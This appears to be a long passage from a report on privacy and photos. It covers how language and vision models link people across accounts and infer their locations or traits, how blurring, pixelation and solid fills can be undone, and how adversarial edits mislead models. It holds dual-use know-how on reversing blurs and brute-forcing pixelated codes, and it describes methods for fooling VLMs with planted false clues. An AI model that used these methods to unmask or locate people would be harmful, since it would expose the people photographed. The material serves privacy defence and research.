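Three open models named between 15% and 28% of the interviewees from memory, because these people had public profiles and had once invited questions from strangers on Reddit. When Wen and Li examined 1,250 real interviews, they could verify only 43 matches (3.4%). The gap shows how much success depends on who is being sought, although the true number of matches may be higher because the real interviews came without an answer key.

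A model may also find a person's name before refusing to give it. In one comparison, instructions to protect privacy reduced the models' accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the model had already retrieved it, and the name could remain in the record of the search.

### Why a confident match may be wrong

Linking gets harder as the collection grows, but only gradually. In a separate test, Lermen and colleagues matched LinkedIn profiles with Hacker News accounts. When their system was tuned so that nine in ten of its matches were correct, it found 68% of the true matches among 1,000 accounts and 55% among 89,000. They estimate 27% for 100 million accounts, but that extrapolates to a collection more than a thousand times larger than any they tested.

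People who share more are also easier to find. When the only clues were opinions about films, the system found 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned at least ten. Each opinion adds a few bits of identifying information, unless everybody holds it.

In both tests every person had a matching account in the collection, but a stranger in a photo may have none. Lermen and colleagues express the share of matches that are correct, known as precision, as

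precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

where π is the share of people who have a match in the collection. T is the share of those people whom the system matches correctly, and M is the share it matches with somebody else. F is the share of people without a match for whom it still names someone.

Suppose that T is 50% and that M and F are both 2%. If everyone has a match, 96% of the system's answers are right. This falls to 71% if one person in ten has a match, and to 20% if one in a hundred does. The system compares profiles equally well in all three cases, but when fewer people have a match, there are more people for whom any name would be wrong.

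Lermen and colleagues report that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, their system could find 9% of the matches with 90% precision. To do that, it would have to give a wrong match to only about one in a million people who have none. They tested 5,000 such people, far too few to measure a rate that low, so the 9% is very uncertain. They acknowledge that results vary greatly when matches are this rare.

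A model's stated confidence can help filter out wrong names. The six best configurations in Wen and Li's test got 18% to 45% of all their proposed names right, compared with 89% to 97% of those they labelled as high or very high confidence. But the labels mean different things in different models. Names that Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled "very high" were right 97% of the time, but those it labelled "high" only 44% of the time.

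### Adding facts from photos and phones

An app that runs on someone's phone and has access to their photos can add facts to a profile of them without first working out who they are. In 2024, *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* tested seven VLMs on images in which the clues to the owner's personal attributes did not come from pictures of people. The models inferred these attributes with up to 77.6% accuracy, and more capable models did better. This figure is hard to interpret without the number of possible answers, since a guess is right about half the time for sex but rarely for occupation.

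*Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (Radway, Robert and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 465 people in the United States let language models analyse data from their own phones. The system, Priva-See, used contacts, calendar entries, the current location and up to ten photos that it selected as likely to be revealing. It then showed each participant five inferences about their life.

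Participants rated 48.8% of the inferences as accurate and 16.7% as somewhat accurate. They rated 13.1% as somewhat inaccurate and 17.8% as extremely inaccurate, with the remaining 3.6% in between. Location was the most common subject, followed by finances and relationships, and 8.5% of the inferences concerned medical conditions. A few contained direct identifiers, including exact addresses (1.9%) and, in one case, an insurance policy number.

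These ratings cover only the inferences that the system selected as the most sensitive, specific and likely to be right. Some were also vague enough to fit many people, such as being a suburban homeowner with a moderate to high income. Radway and colleagues argue that a large company with more data and computing power would do better. That is likely for facts that depend on enough photos or calendar entries, but more computing power wouldn't correct a false assumption about someone's neighbourhood.

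Assumptions about income caused a third of the inaccuracies, more than any other type of error. The system often inferred that people living in wealthy areas were wealthy themselves. This mistake may have been more frequent because an unusually large share of the study's participants had low incomes. Wrong dates caused 18.7% of the inaccuracies, for example when the system treated an activity that had ended as current. Another 11.9% were facts about somebody else. One participant's photos showed her daughter with a horse, and the system inferred that the participant herself owned or rode one.

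The study provides less evidence about photos than about phones. The models cited photos in only 15.1% of their explanations, less than any other kind of data, and location in 36.3%. These figures may not show what the models relied on. *The Pervasive Blind Spot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested VLMs on 508 everyday videos from 58 people. The VLMs inferred personal attributes better than human evaluators, but their explanations were unreliable. They often cited common objects such as mobile phones, which made their answers less accurate.

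After seeing the inferences, Priva-See's participants were less willing to share each of the four kinds of data with apps. Willingness fell most for photos and least for contacts, which few people had wanted to share before. In an optional final question, 52% said they would change how they grant permissions and 28% said they would not. Thirteen people said they would be more comfortable sharing. Participants stated these intentions just after an experiment about privacy, and there was no comparison group, so the results may overstate any lasting change.

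Participants felt comfortable with 66% of the accurate inferences but with only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones. Some liked flattering mistakes about their career or income, but one participant whose income the system had overestimated worried that the tax authorities or a burglar might believe the estimate.

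## How well blurring, pixelation and masking work

People can make such links harder by blurring, pixelating, covering or replacing part of a photo before they share it. Some of these methods leave much of the original information in the picture, even though all four may look equally effective on a phone screen. None of them protects a face that the software failed to detect, as happened in CommonPool.

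### What each method does to the pixels

Blurring replaces each pixel with an average of the pixels around it. Gaussian blur, the usual version, gives the nearest pixels the most weight. Pixelation divides the area into blocks and gives every pixel in a block the block's average colour. A solid fill replaces the whole area with one colour, usually black, so none of the original values remain. Inpainting replaces the area with content that an AI model generates to match the surroundings, such as a plain wall in place of a street sign.

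Blurring is the weakest of the three methods because it can sometimes be reversed. Suppose three pixels in a row have brightness values of 100, 20 and 220, and a simple blur replaces each of the last two with the average of its original value and that of the pixel to its left. The blurred values are 60 and 120. The first pixel is outside the blurred area, so anyone can see that it is 100. The second must then have been 20 (2 × 60 − 100) and the third 220 (2 × 120 − 20). Pixelation would instead give both hidden pixels their average, 120. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, 241 different pairs of values have that average, and nothing in the picture shows which pair is right.

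Blurring mostly spreads information out, while pixelation discards some of it. Blurring software also loses a little information because it rounds its averages to whole numbers. Reversing the blur magnifies these rounding errors, which makes a strong blur harder to undo than a weak one.

### Why a pixelated code is easy to recover

The number of possible originals matters as much as the method used to hide them. A four-digit code has only 10,000 possible values. Someone who knows the font and block size can draw each one, pixelate it the same way and see which match the picture, without reversing the pixelation.

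If a four-digit code is pixelated with blocks exactly the size of one digit, it becomes four grey squares. Nobody could read them by eye, but an 8 has more ink than a 1 and gives a darker square. If the 9 is an upside-down 6, those two digits give the same shade. If all the other digits differ in shade, a code without a 6 or a 9 is the only one that matches its squares, and even 6969 has only 16 matches. A single block over the whole code hides much more, because it can have at most 256 shades of grey, so on average at least 39 codes share each shade. With a solid fill, all 10,000 codes match.

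Hill, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *On the (In)effectiveness of Mosaicing and Blurring as Tools for Document Redaction*, recovered longer text without trying every possibility. They used a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that infers a hidden sequence (here, characters) from imperfect traces of it. After training on 10,000 random seven-digit numbers, the model could recover pixelated account numbers in the typeface of US cheques over a wide range of block sizes, though accuracy fell as the blocks approached the size of the font.

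English sentences were easier to recover because some letter sequences are much more likely than others. With blocks as large as the font size, the model scored 91 to 96%, on a scale where text scoring 70% is still easy to understand. But someone first had to work out the font, the block size and the exact position of the blocks, and an error of a few pixels in the position ruined the result.

Hill and colleagues recommend covering text with a solid bar. The bar still shows how long the hidden text is, and in 2004 two researchers used letter widths to find which phrase on a short list best fitted under a bar. Replacing the text with a placeholder in the original document and making a new image avoids revealing the length. Someone who has photographed a parcel can't retype the label, but they can extend the bar well past the ends of the address.

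### Reversing a blur

The most thorough recent comparison is *Privacy Blur* (Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2025), from Meta's research lab FAIR. It tests four ways to hide faces and licence plates in image collections that others will use for training: blurring, pixelation, a black fill (which the paper calls cropping) and DP-Pix, which pixelates the area, adds random noise to each block and blurs the result.

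Their attacker knows the exact software, its settings and which area it has changed. This is generous to the attacker but not far-fetched, since some publishers of datasets release their code and the edges of a blurred area are often visible. The attack looks for an image that would produce the published one:

x* = argminₓ ‖y − G(x, p)‖

Here y is the published image, G is the obscuring method and p is its settings. The program starts with random noise as its first guess. Over thousands of steps, it applies G to the guess, measures the difference between the result and y, and adjusts the guess to reduce that difference. To make this work on ordinary software, the researchers reproduced the rounding and other quirks of two widely used image libraries.

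The researchers considered it unethical to test whether the attack could identify real people, so they used handwritten digits, house numbers and licence plates instead. The table shows the percentage of characters that a recognition model read correctly before and after the attack. "4 × 4" means 16 blocks cover the whole digit or plate, and "1 × 1" means one block of a single average colour covers it.

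| Method | Handwritten digits | House-number digits | Licence-plate characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker blur | 47.8 → 79.8 | 56.8 → 84.2 | 35 → 88 |
| Stronger blur | 12.9 → 58.8 | 29.6 → 55.4 | 26 → 60 |
| Pixelation, 4 × 4 | 23.5 → 23.4 | 25.9 → 25.9 | 24.6 → 24.6 |
| Pixelation, 1 × 1 | 5.6 → 5.6 | 19.6 → 19.6 | 22 → 22 |

The attack made blurred characters much easier to read but did not help with pixelated ones. If errors are independent, 88% accuracy per character means that all seven characters of a plate are right about 41% of the time (0.88⁷). At 60% per character, the figure is about 3%. The plate reader scored 22% even on a single flat colour, perhaps because it had learned the fixed structure of European plates, so scores near 22% mean that it read almost nothing. The plates were also blurred fairly lightly, with a radius of 1/50 or 1/40 of the image's diagonal, compared with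 1/10 or 1/7 for the digits.

In a second attack, the researchers trained a classifier on obscured digits and the right answers. It read 83.5% of the handwritten digits behind 4 × 4 pixelation, where the reversal attack had gained nothing. Like the program that compares 10,000 codes, it only had to choose among known possibilities. It read 55.1% of the house-number digits at that setting and 23.8% with 2 × 2 blocks, hardly better than the 19.6% it got from a single colour. It did better on blurred digits, reading 95.8% of the handwritten digits and 72% of the house-number digits even with the stronger blur.

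Mahloujifar and colleagues conclude that pixelation is a good alternative to blurring if the blocks are coarse enough. Their settings are far coarser than the mosaic newspapers usually put over a face. A single average colour is practically a solid fill, and even 4 × 4 blocks leave no recognisable eyes or mouth. These results therefore give little support for using a mosaic that still looks like a face.

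Training on images with obscured faces reduced accuracy only slightly. A standard image classifier was right 75.9% of the time after training on unaltered pictures, 75.0% after training on blurred faces, 75.4% with one average colour per face and 75.1% with black boxes. The researchers describe blurring as the most useful of the methods, yet it gave the lowest accuracy in this test. Blurring did slightly better than black boxes in estimating body poses, where one accuracy measure fell from 63.5 to 61.7 with blurring and to 61.0 with black boxes. Its main advantage is probably that it looks better, which the researchers did not measure.

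### Recognising a face or inventing one

Someone who wants to know which of 40 colleagues is in a blurred photo has only 40 possibilities to compare. McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov (2016) tested this situation in *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning* by training a small neural network on photos of 40 people whose faces had been blurred with YouTube's tool. The network named the right person in 57.75% of new blurred photos, compared with 2.5% for random guessing. The researchers could not recognise the blurred faces themselves.

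In a test with 530 celebrities, the network correctly identified 57.6% of pixelated faces and 75.5% of unaltered ones. The blocks measured 16 × 16 pixels, so each picture had 14 × 14 blocks and kept far more detail than the coarse settings in *Privacy Blur* allow.

The attacker in these tests knows the obscuring method and has other photos of every candidate. *FairDeFace* (2025), a framework for testing ways to hide faces, also assumes that an attacker trying to identify someone knows the method. A school, an employer or a social network has a set of candidates like this, but a passing stranger does not. As in a face search, if the right person isn't among the candidates, the neural network matches the photo to someone else.

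Covering only part of a face may do almost nothing to prevent recognition. McPherson and colleagues mention earlier work in which software recognised 99% of faces behind a small rectangle over the eyes and the top of the nose. Pixelation is weaker in video because the image shifts behind the grid, so each frame averages the face slightly differently. Other researchers have combined frames to recover detail that no single frame contains.

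Software can turn a pixelated face into a sharp portrait without a list of candidates, but the portrait does not establish who the person is, because countless faces average out to the same blocks. The pixelated picture is itself a perfect solution for the attack in *Privacy Blur*, because pixelating it again changes nothing. An image generator can add eyes and wrinkles that fit the blocks, but these come from other people's photos in its training data. If someone uploads the portrait to a face search engine, the top result may be a different person who resembles it. Reversing a blur is different because it uses information still in the picture. Mahloujifar and colleagues also ran their attack on blurred faces but did not test whether anyone could recognise the results.

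Inpainting can hide a face without leaving a box or smudge by replacing it with a new one. With *NullFace* (2025), one such method, face recognition still identified 0.08% of people on one dataset and 0.11% on another. Trying to reverse the replacement raised these rates to only 0.31% and 0.35%. However, that attacker lacked some of the settings, whereas the attacker in *Privacy Blur* knew them all.

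Some anonymization methods replace a face in a way that can be reversed. *Secure and reversible face anonymization with diffusion models* (2025) describes one designed to restore the original face well enough for face recognition to identify the person again. In the paper's comparison, another supposedly reversible method produced faces that did not match the originals. A hospital might have good reason to want a reversible method, but a parent posting a picture of a child does not.

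### What a VLM answers about an obscured photo

Most people who upload a photo to a chatbot won't try to undo a blur, so it also matters what ordinary questions reveal. In *Assessing Privacy Preservation and Utility in Online Vision-Language Models*, Chaudhari, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used 736 photos of 11 well-known landmarks. They blurred one copy of each photo and masked another by replacing sensitive objects with placeholders. They then asked eight questions about each version, covering topics such as the location or a person's job. They tested LLaVA-1.5, an old open model, rather than an online service as the title suggests.

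Each answer received a leakage score from 0 to 1 based on how much personal information it seemed to contain. Scores were 0.1 or lower for 90% of answers about the blurred photos and 86% of answers about the masked photos.

A photo could easily get a low leakage score without any editing. A picture of a monument, for example, may not reveal anyone's marital status. The percentages cover only the edited photos, so they don't show how often the originals would have scored just as low. The score also depends on what an answer contains, whether or not it is true. Obscuring objects raised the leakage score for the question about marital status, possibly because the model made something up. Answers about location changed least, probably because buildings and other clues were still visible.

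The model answered fixed questions about the picture as it was, and nobody tried to reverse the blur or compare the photo with a list of candidates, so these figures don't show that a blur resists a determined attacker. The test's limits may also explain why blurring did slightly better than masking here but much worse than a black fill in *Privacy Blur*. Chaudhari and colleagues write that masking offers stronger privacy, but the 90% and 86% figures don't support this.

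Blurring or masking part of a photo can also lead a VLM to describe things that aren't there, which could attach a false detail to a real person if the hidden part is a face or document. In *Do Not Leave a Gap*, Guesmi and Shafique (2026) blurred or masked objects and asked three older models to describe the pictures. When they hid the chickens in a picture of chickens near a fence, the model described dogs or cows. They argue that the model fills the gap with whatever usually appears in such a scene. Instead of blurring or masking, they propose an edit designed to mislead the model.

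Telling the model that a photo has been edited seems to help it answer questions about the photo. In *Query-Guided Visual Minimization for Selective Disclosure to Cloud VLMs*, Zaree, Malayil and colleagues (2026) added a note to each question about an edited photo, explaining that the black areas were intentional. In one test on street scenes, 82.6% of answers with the note kept the key information from the model's answer about the original photo, compared with 67.4% without it.

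### Covering only the risky parts

A blind person may photograph a bank statement to ask which company sent it. Covering the whole page protects the account number but makes the question impossible to answer. In *Beyond Blanket Masking*, Murrugarra-LLerena, Niu and colleagues (2025) developed a system that blacks out only the high-risk text. It ranks each type of detail by risk, using 5,906 news stories about identity theft. Names, addresses and social security numbers score high because their exposure often led to fraud or to the loss of other details.

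The researchers tested it on photos that blind and low-vision people had taken of props, such as fake credit cards. Covering only the high-risk text preserved 26% more of the image than covering the whole object. Three small VLMs recognised the private object an average of 45 percentage points more often. The models also classed 11% more questions as answerable, though nobody checked whether their answers would have been right.

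Human raters scored the selective masks only slightly lower for privacy than masks over the whole object, with an average of 3.9 out of 5 compared with 4.2. But an average can hide serious failures, such as a single uncovered card number. In one photo the system missed the name on a partly visible credit card, and in another it missed a name within a letter. It also struggled with signatures, QR codes and barcodes, so it could have left a barcode like the one on Tony Abbott's boarding pass visible.

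The risk scores measure only financial loss. A pregnancy test box therefore stays fully visible, although its owner may want to hide it far more than a bank statement. Murrugarra-LLerena and colleagues acknowledge that the scores leave out emotional distress and people's own preferences.

What needs covering also depends on the user's question. A name badge can be covered if she asks about the colour of the jacket, but not if she asks what the badge says. The program by Zaree and colleagues runs on the user's own computer. Before a photo goes to a cloud service, the program blacks out whatever doesn't seem necessary for answering the question. The table shows results for 186 questions about 65 photos. Claude Opus 5.5 answered the questions, and other software tried to recover the faces and text that weren't needed for the answers.

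| What the program covered | Correct answers | Faces identified | Private text recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.1% | 98.9% | 80.2% |
| All sensitive items | 28.9% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Items the question didn't need | 86.5% | 4.5% | 23.3% |

Covering everything sensitive protected people best but made most questions unanswerable. The selective version kept nearly all the usefulness but left more than a fifth of the unneeded private text uncovered. In a separate set of photos taken by blind people, the researchers examined 30 such leaks and found that 28 occurred because the program had classified unneeded text as necessary. That risk may be acceptable for a question about a jacket, but covering every sensitive item is safer for a photo on a public page, where no single question determines what must stay visible.

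### What a hidden face leaves visible

Covering a face completely doesn't make a person anonymous. Mahloujifar and colleagues give the example of a footballer whose uniform and shirt number reveal who he is, and they leave such clues out of their tests. The school badge, the parcel label and the street outside would still be visible if the father in the kitchen example put a black box over his daughter's face.

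Researchers were using more than faces to recognise people in photos well before VLMs. *Beyond Frontal Faces* (2015) reports that only 52% of the people in a large collection of Flickr photos had a clear frontal face, so it also used hair, clothes, glasses and posture. Clothes were a good clue within one album but less reliable across several, or where many people dressed alike, as in sport or the army. School uniforms therefore make children hard to tell apart, but they also reveal which school the children attend.

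*Person Recognition in Personal Photo Collections* (2015) also uses body shape, apparent age and gender, and the scene to recognise people. Its system failed to recognise a surfer from the head and body alone. Companions can also help identify someone, but *Unifying Identification and Context Learning for Person Recognition* (2018) notes that it takes several photos to learn whom a person usually spends time with. All these systems need other, labelled photos of the person. A classmate or a social network may have plenty, and a stranger could start looking for them through one friend whose face is uncovered and whose profile has tagged photos.

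Where a photo was taken is even harder to hide. Zaree and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to locate photos from DoxBench. It placed 58.3% of cases within 25 kilometres of the true location when the photos were unedited, and 23.0% when black boxes covered all the sensitive items the software had found.

Blurring the text in a street scene does little to hide the location. In the *VeilLens* tests by Jin, Li and Sun, it only reduced the share of photos that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview located to within half a kilometre from 40.2% to 37.6%. Their own program uses a VLM to find clues to the location, replaces them by inpainting and then checks the edited picture for more. This reduced the share to 14.6%, but the model still located 52.8% of the photos to within 100 kilometres. Inpainting also adds things that were never there, which may not matter in a holiday photo but would be unacceptable in a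 news report.

### Matching the method to the detail

| Detail | Suitable method | What may still be exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Code, name or address | Solid fill that extends past the text | The kind of document; the same text elsewhere in the photo |
| Barcode or QR code | Solid fill over the whole code | The same number in print |
| Face | Solid fill over the whole head, or a replacement that nobody can reverse | Clothes, body, companions and place |
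| Sensitive object, such as a medicine box | Solid fill over the whole object | Other objects that suggest the same thing |
| Street or view from a window | Cropping it out of the photo, or inpainting | Plants, light and building style in the rest of the picture |

A solid fill works only if the shared file no longer contains the original pixels. Some editing programs keep them in a separate layer, and a semi-transparent marker only darkens them. Exporting a new, flattened image with a completely opaque fill is safer.

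Blurring is still reasonable for a passer-by in the background of a holiday photo. It stops most viewers from recognising her and spoils the picture less than a black box. It is a poor choice for a protester or a child in hiding, because the person looking for them may already have other photos of them to compare with the blurred one. In those cases, a picture without people, or no picture at all, is safer than any of these methods.

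## Photo edits designed to mislead models

A black box over a street sign makes it obvious that something is hidden, and a model may still infer the location from the rest of the photo. Some researchers therefore try to edit photos so that they look natural to people but lead a model to give a wrong answer or none. They do this either by slightly changing the colour of many pixels (pixel perturbation) or by changing something people can see, such as the name on a shop sign (semantic editing).

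### Changing pixels or changing clues

A perturbed image x′ is the original x plus a small change δ:

x′ = x + δ, where no value in δ is larger than ε

If ε is 8/255, no colour value changes by more than 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A program adjusts δ over many rounds, each time in the direction that most worsens a model's answer. To find that direction, it needs the model's internal calculations. Outsiders don't have access to those for ChatGPT or Gemini, so researchers optimise δ against an open model instead and hope that the change also works on other models. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2025) used this method in *GeoShield* to stop models from locating photos, and believe they were the first to do so against advanced VLMs.

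Semantic editing doesn't depend on one model's internals. If the edit puts a false street name on a sign, it gives the same false clue to every model and, unfortunately, every person who can read it.

### How GeoCloak selects and edits a clue

Xu and colleagues based GeoCloak on their observations of models' explanations. In one example, a model identified a shopping street as being in Columbus, Ohio, mainly from a Tiffany & Co. shopfront. When the researchers removed the shopfront from the photo, the model still answered Columbus and cited other clues. When they added a plaque naming José Martí instead, the model answered Coral Gables, Florida.

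GeoCloak uses OpenAI's o3 to list the location clues in a photo and rate the relevance of each, *r*, from 0 to 1. It then ranks them by

score = 0.8 × (1 − *v*) + 0.2 × *r*

where *v* is the share of the picture that the clue covers. A street sign that covers 1% of the picture and has a relevance of 0.9 scores 0.97. A distinctive building that covers 40% and has the highest relevance scores only 0.68. This keeps edits small, but the formula can also prefer a useless clue to a decisive one, since a 1% detail with no relevance at all scores 0.79. Xu and colleagues fixed the weights in advance and did not tune them on the test results.

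An image generator then produces three versions of the photo. One removes the top-ranked clue, one replaces it, and one adds a misleading clue. o3 predicts a location for the original and each version, and GeoCloak keeps the version whose predicted location is farthest from the one predicted for the original. The owner doesn't have to supply the true location, but if o3 was wrong about the original, the chosen edit could move its prediction closer to the truth.

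### Accuracy and image quality

Xu and colleagues tested GeoCloak on 172 DoxBench photos, which showed either people away from home or clues in reflections. They compared it with M-Attack-U, a perturbation method, at ε = 16/255. The table gives the percentage of photos for which five of the eight models named the right city or street.

| Model | City: unedited | City: GeoCloak | City: M-Attack-U | Street: unedited | Street: GeoCloak | Street: M-Attack-U |
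|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 28.6 | 9.4 | 7.5 | 13.4 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5 | 32.2 | 9.5 | 8.8 | 13.5 | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6 | 11.8 | 10.3 | 12.1 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 21.1 | 5.3 | 4.0 | 10.2 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o | 14.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

GeoCloak hides the country less well. GPT-5 still named the right country for 83.4% of the edited photos, compared with 98.8% of the originals. On a second set of 600 Street View images from 60 cities, Gemini 2.5 Pro still named the right city for 26.4% of the edited images, down from 67.3% of the originals.

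M-Attack-U reduced city and street accuracy about as much as GeoCloak did, and with 172 photos, a gap of 0.6 percentage points amounts to one photo. But twenty volunteers judged only 2.4% of M-Attack-U's photos natural, compared with 85.4% of GeoCloak's and 98.1% of the originals. Xu and colleagues note that many perturbation methods shrink images heavily. If M-Attack-U did so here, part of its effect may have come from making small text unreadable to the models.

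Three automatic quality scores, where lower is better, separated the methods less clearly than the volunteers did. The median NIQE score was 3.3 for the originals, 2.6 to 3.4 for GeoCloak's three kinds of edit, and 6.5 for M-Attack-U. The median BRISQUE scores, in the same order, were 31.1, 21.6 to 31.9, and 33.9. On PIQE, M-Attack-U scored almost the same as the originals (40.7 against 40.3), although the volunteers rejected nearly all its pictures.

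Adding false clues lowered accuracy more than hiding or removing real ones. With o3, covering the chosen clue with a white patch lowered city accuracy from 28.6% to only 25.4%, and removing it with the image generator lowered accuracy to 22.1%. Replacing the clue lowered accuracy to 15.4%, adding a misleading one to 13.2%, and picking the best of the three versions to 9.4%.

### Choosing a false location that fits the scene

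*Not Where You Think* describes GeoShift, a defence that edits several clues in a photo so that they all point to the same false place. The test used 525 outdoor photos. Landmark-like images had been removed, first by software that compared each picture with the phrase "a photo of a landmark" and then by eye.

Gemini 3 Flash used signs in 69.2% of the cases where its guess was within 1 kilometre of the true location, and small street fixtures in 65.7%. When its answers were only roughly right, it relied more on plants, climate and terrain. GeoShift therefore leaves the landscape unchanged and searches for a distant place with a similar landscape. It then changes about three small details to match that place and may add a faint watermark with the false location.

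Edits planned by Gemini 3 Flash reduced the share of photos that the same model placed within 1 kilometre of their true location from 25.7% to 3.8%, and the share within 25 kilometres from 58.5% to 12.0%. Its median error rose from 9.2 to 1,156 kilometres. GPT-5 mini, which did not help plan the edits, placed 2.5% of the photos within 1 kilometre, down from 17.0%.

Removing clues again had little effect. GPT-5 mini placed 48.4% of the original photos within 25 kilometres of their true location, and 44.0% after the researchers removed the revealing details. With GeoShift, the share fell to 9.1%.

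An open model, Qwen3-VL-30B, can plan GeoShift's edits on a local computer, but Gemini 3 Flash still placed 9.3% of the photos edited this way within 1 kilometre of where they were taken. The researchers used Google's image editor to make the edits, so the unprotected photos still went to Google.

### Private traits and training on someone's photos

GeoCloak and GeoShift protect against someone who shows a photo to an existing model and asks where it was taken. The same person could instead ask about the owner's income, job, health or marital status. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Who Can See Through You?*, perturbed 522 everyday photos to make models decline such questions but continue to answer ordinary ones, which social networks need for tagging and recommendations. Their program minimises

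0.6 × L(private) + 0.4 × L(ordinary)

The first term is small when the model is likely to decline private questions, and the second is small when the model is unlikely to decline ordinary ones.

The table shows the percentage of questions that three older open models answered.

| Model | Private: before | Private: after | Ordinary: before | Ordinary: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP2 | 77.5 | 23.6 | 95.2 | 90.5 |
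| InstructBLIP | 93.6 | 13.6 | 97.0 | 94.7 |
| Otter | 93.1 | 24.8 | 93.4 | 88.6 |

Fan and colleagues report an average of 17.3% for private questions after protection, but these three figures average 20.6%. The protection also worked less well on private questions that the program had not used during optimisation. InstructBLIP answered 31.6% of those.

*DP2-VL* (Miao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) deals with a different threat, in which someone collects a small set of a person's photos and fine-tunes a model (trains it further) on them, along with texts that give the person's name, possessions or relationships. The model can then name the person in a photo it was not trained on, so private people are at risk even if the original model never learned their names.

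DP2-VL alters photos before their owner posts them. It pushes each image's vectors in the opposite direction from the unedited photo's, so what a model learns from protected photos doesn't carry over to ordinary ones. In tests, LLaVA-1.5-7B revealed the person's identity for 94.0% of new photos when it was fine-tuned on unprotected photos, and for 2.1% when all the training photos were protected.

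A defence against one of these threats may do nothing about the others. Changing a street sign in a photo does not stop anyone from training a model on the face beside it. DP2-VL leaves the sign readable, and Miao and colleagues did not test whether the method hides a location.

### Other models and newer models

Fan and colleagues' protection barely works on models it wasn't built for. Each model answered 32 to 36% of the private questions not used to optimise the protection when the photos were protected against that model, but 66 to 93% when they were protected against another. This is a serious weakness because a photo's owner can't know which model a stranger will use.

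Miao and colleagues report that DP2-VL also works on Qwen-VL and MiniGPT-v2, but they made new protected photos for each model. Their results therefore don't show that a single protected photo can resist several models.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of newer models, using a separate system they built that is also called GeoCloak. It edits a photo repeatedly, for up to 20 rounds, until Gemini 2.5 Pro no longer names the right country. It mostly uses semantic edits but can add a perturbation. The test set had a little over 1,000 photos after the researchers excluded those dominated by famous landmarks. The table shows how often four models named the right city when asked directly.

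| Model | Unedited | M-Attack | GeoShield | Wu's GeoCloak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 46.9 | 25.2 | 17.7 | 13.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.3 | 32.3 | 26.0 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.5 | 21.5 | 17.1 | 12.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.3 | 37.3 | 33.2 | 13.8 |

M-Attack did much worse here than in Xu and colleagues' test, probably in part because Wu and colleagues allowed changes only half as large (ε = 8/255). All three defences were less effective on the newer Gemini model. With GeoShield, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 54% of its original accuracy and Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 65%. With Wu's GeoCloak, they kept 20% and 27%. Semantic edits therefore seem to remain effective longer, but GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro already have stronger successors, and a better model may detect more contradictions between a false sign and the street around it.

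Models already detect some misleading edits. In 65% of GeoShift's failures, the model identified the conflict between clues and rejected the false ones. When Wu and colleagues warned five models that a photo might contain altered clues, the models' accuracy at identifying the city rose from 11.1% to 15.9% on protected photos. The warning slightly lowered accuracy on unprotected photos because the models sometimes rejected genuine clues.

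Perturbations can be less conspicuous than M-Attack's. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, change the compressed representation that an image generator uses instead of changing pixels directly. Three raters gave the edited photos more than 4.85 out of 5 for naturalness. On DoxBench photos that show both a person and a home, the method hid the street much better than the city. Gemini 2.5 Pro placed 3.0% of the edited photos within 1 kilometre of their true location, down from 18.2%, and 46.4% within 25 kilometres, down from 61.1%.

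### Compression, resizing and clean-up

Social networks often compress and shrink photos, which can damage a perturbation. Semantic edits should survive as long as the altered sign stays readable. Compressing GeoShift's photos raised the share that GPT-5 mini placed within 25 kilometres only slightly, from 9.1% to 10.5%, and resizing left it unchanged. For Wu's GeoCloak, compression raised average city accuracy from 11.1% to 11.5%. Xu and colleagues didn't include such a test in their main experiments.

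Perturbations vary in how well they withstand image processing. The edits by Wang and colleagues still worked after a small set of photos was shrunk and compressed, and GPT-5's average error rose slightly, from 194 to 208 kilometres. DP2-VL held up less well. When the protected images were not altered further, the fine-tuned model revealed the person's identity for 2.1% of new photos. That rate rose to 16.5% after moderate JPEG compression of the protected images, 24.4% after stronger compression and 32.4% after a noticeable blur.

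Protective edits hold up less well against deliberate removal. Software that removes perturbations reduced GPT-5's average error on Wang and colleagues' photos from 194 to 50 kilometres, still above the 20 kilometres for unprotected photos. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that ordinary image-editing models can also remove a wide range of protective perturbations, and do it better than specialised tools.

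The attacker also has the advantage of acting after the owner. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) points out that the owner must choose a protection before releasing the image, while anyone who downloads it can process it later and choose a different model. Clean-up can remove a perturbation, but it can't restore a street name the owner has overwritten. The attacker would have to infer the location from other clues or find the original photo.

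### Photos already online

None of these methods changes copies that other people already have. If the original is still online, someone can compare it with the edited version and see which clue the owner wanted to hide. In the tests of both GeoCloak systems, the attacker has only the edited photo.

Miao and colleagues measured how much a few unprotected photos matter when someone fine-tunes a model. The table shows how often the model revealed the person's identity in new photos, for different numbers of protected training photos.

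| Training photos protected | Asked to describe the photo | Asked targeted questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 95.2% |
| 20% | 84.6% | 89.1% |
| 40% | 83.6% | 85.1% |
| 60% | 58.6% | 76.0% |
| 80% | 50.7% | 66.5% |
| All | 2.1% | 7.2% |

The model still identified a person about half the time when four in five of their photos were protected. Someone who has posted pictures of herself for ten years would therefore gain little by protecting only new ones, unless she could also remove most of the old ones. Unprotected photos of her that friends post would also help the model identify her.

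Comparing several edited photos of one place can also reveal the edits. If GeoShift makes one photo of a street appear to be from Sydney and another from Lisbon, a viewer who compares them will know that at least one is false. GeoShift suggests choosing one false location for all photos of the same place, but this wouldn't help if an unedited photo of that place is already public.

### When protection makes a photo untrue

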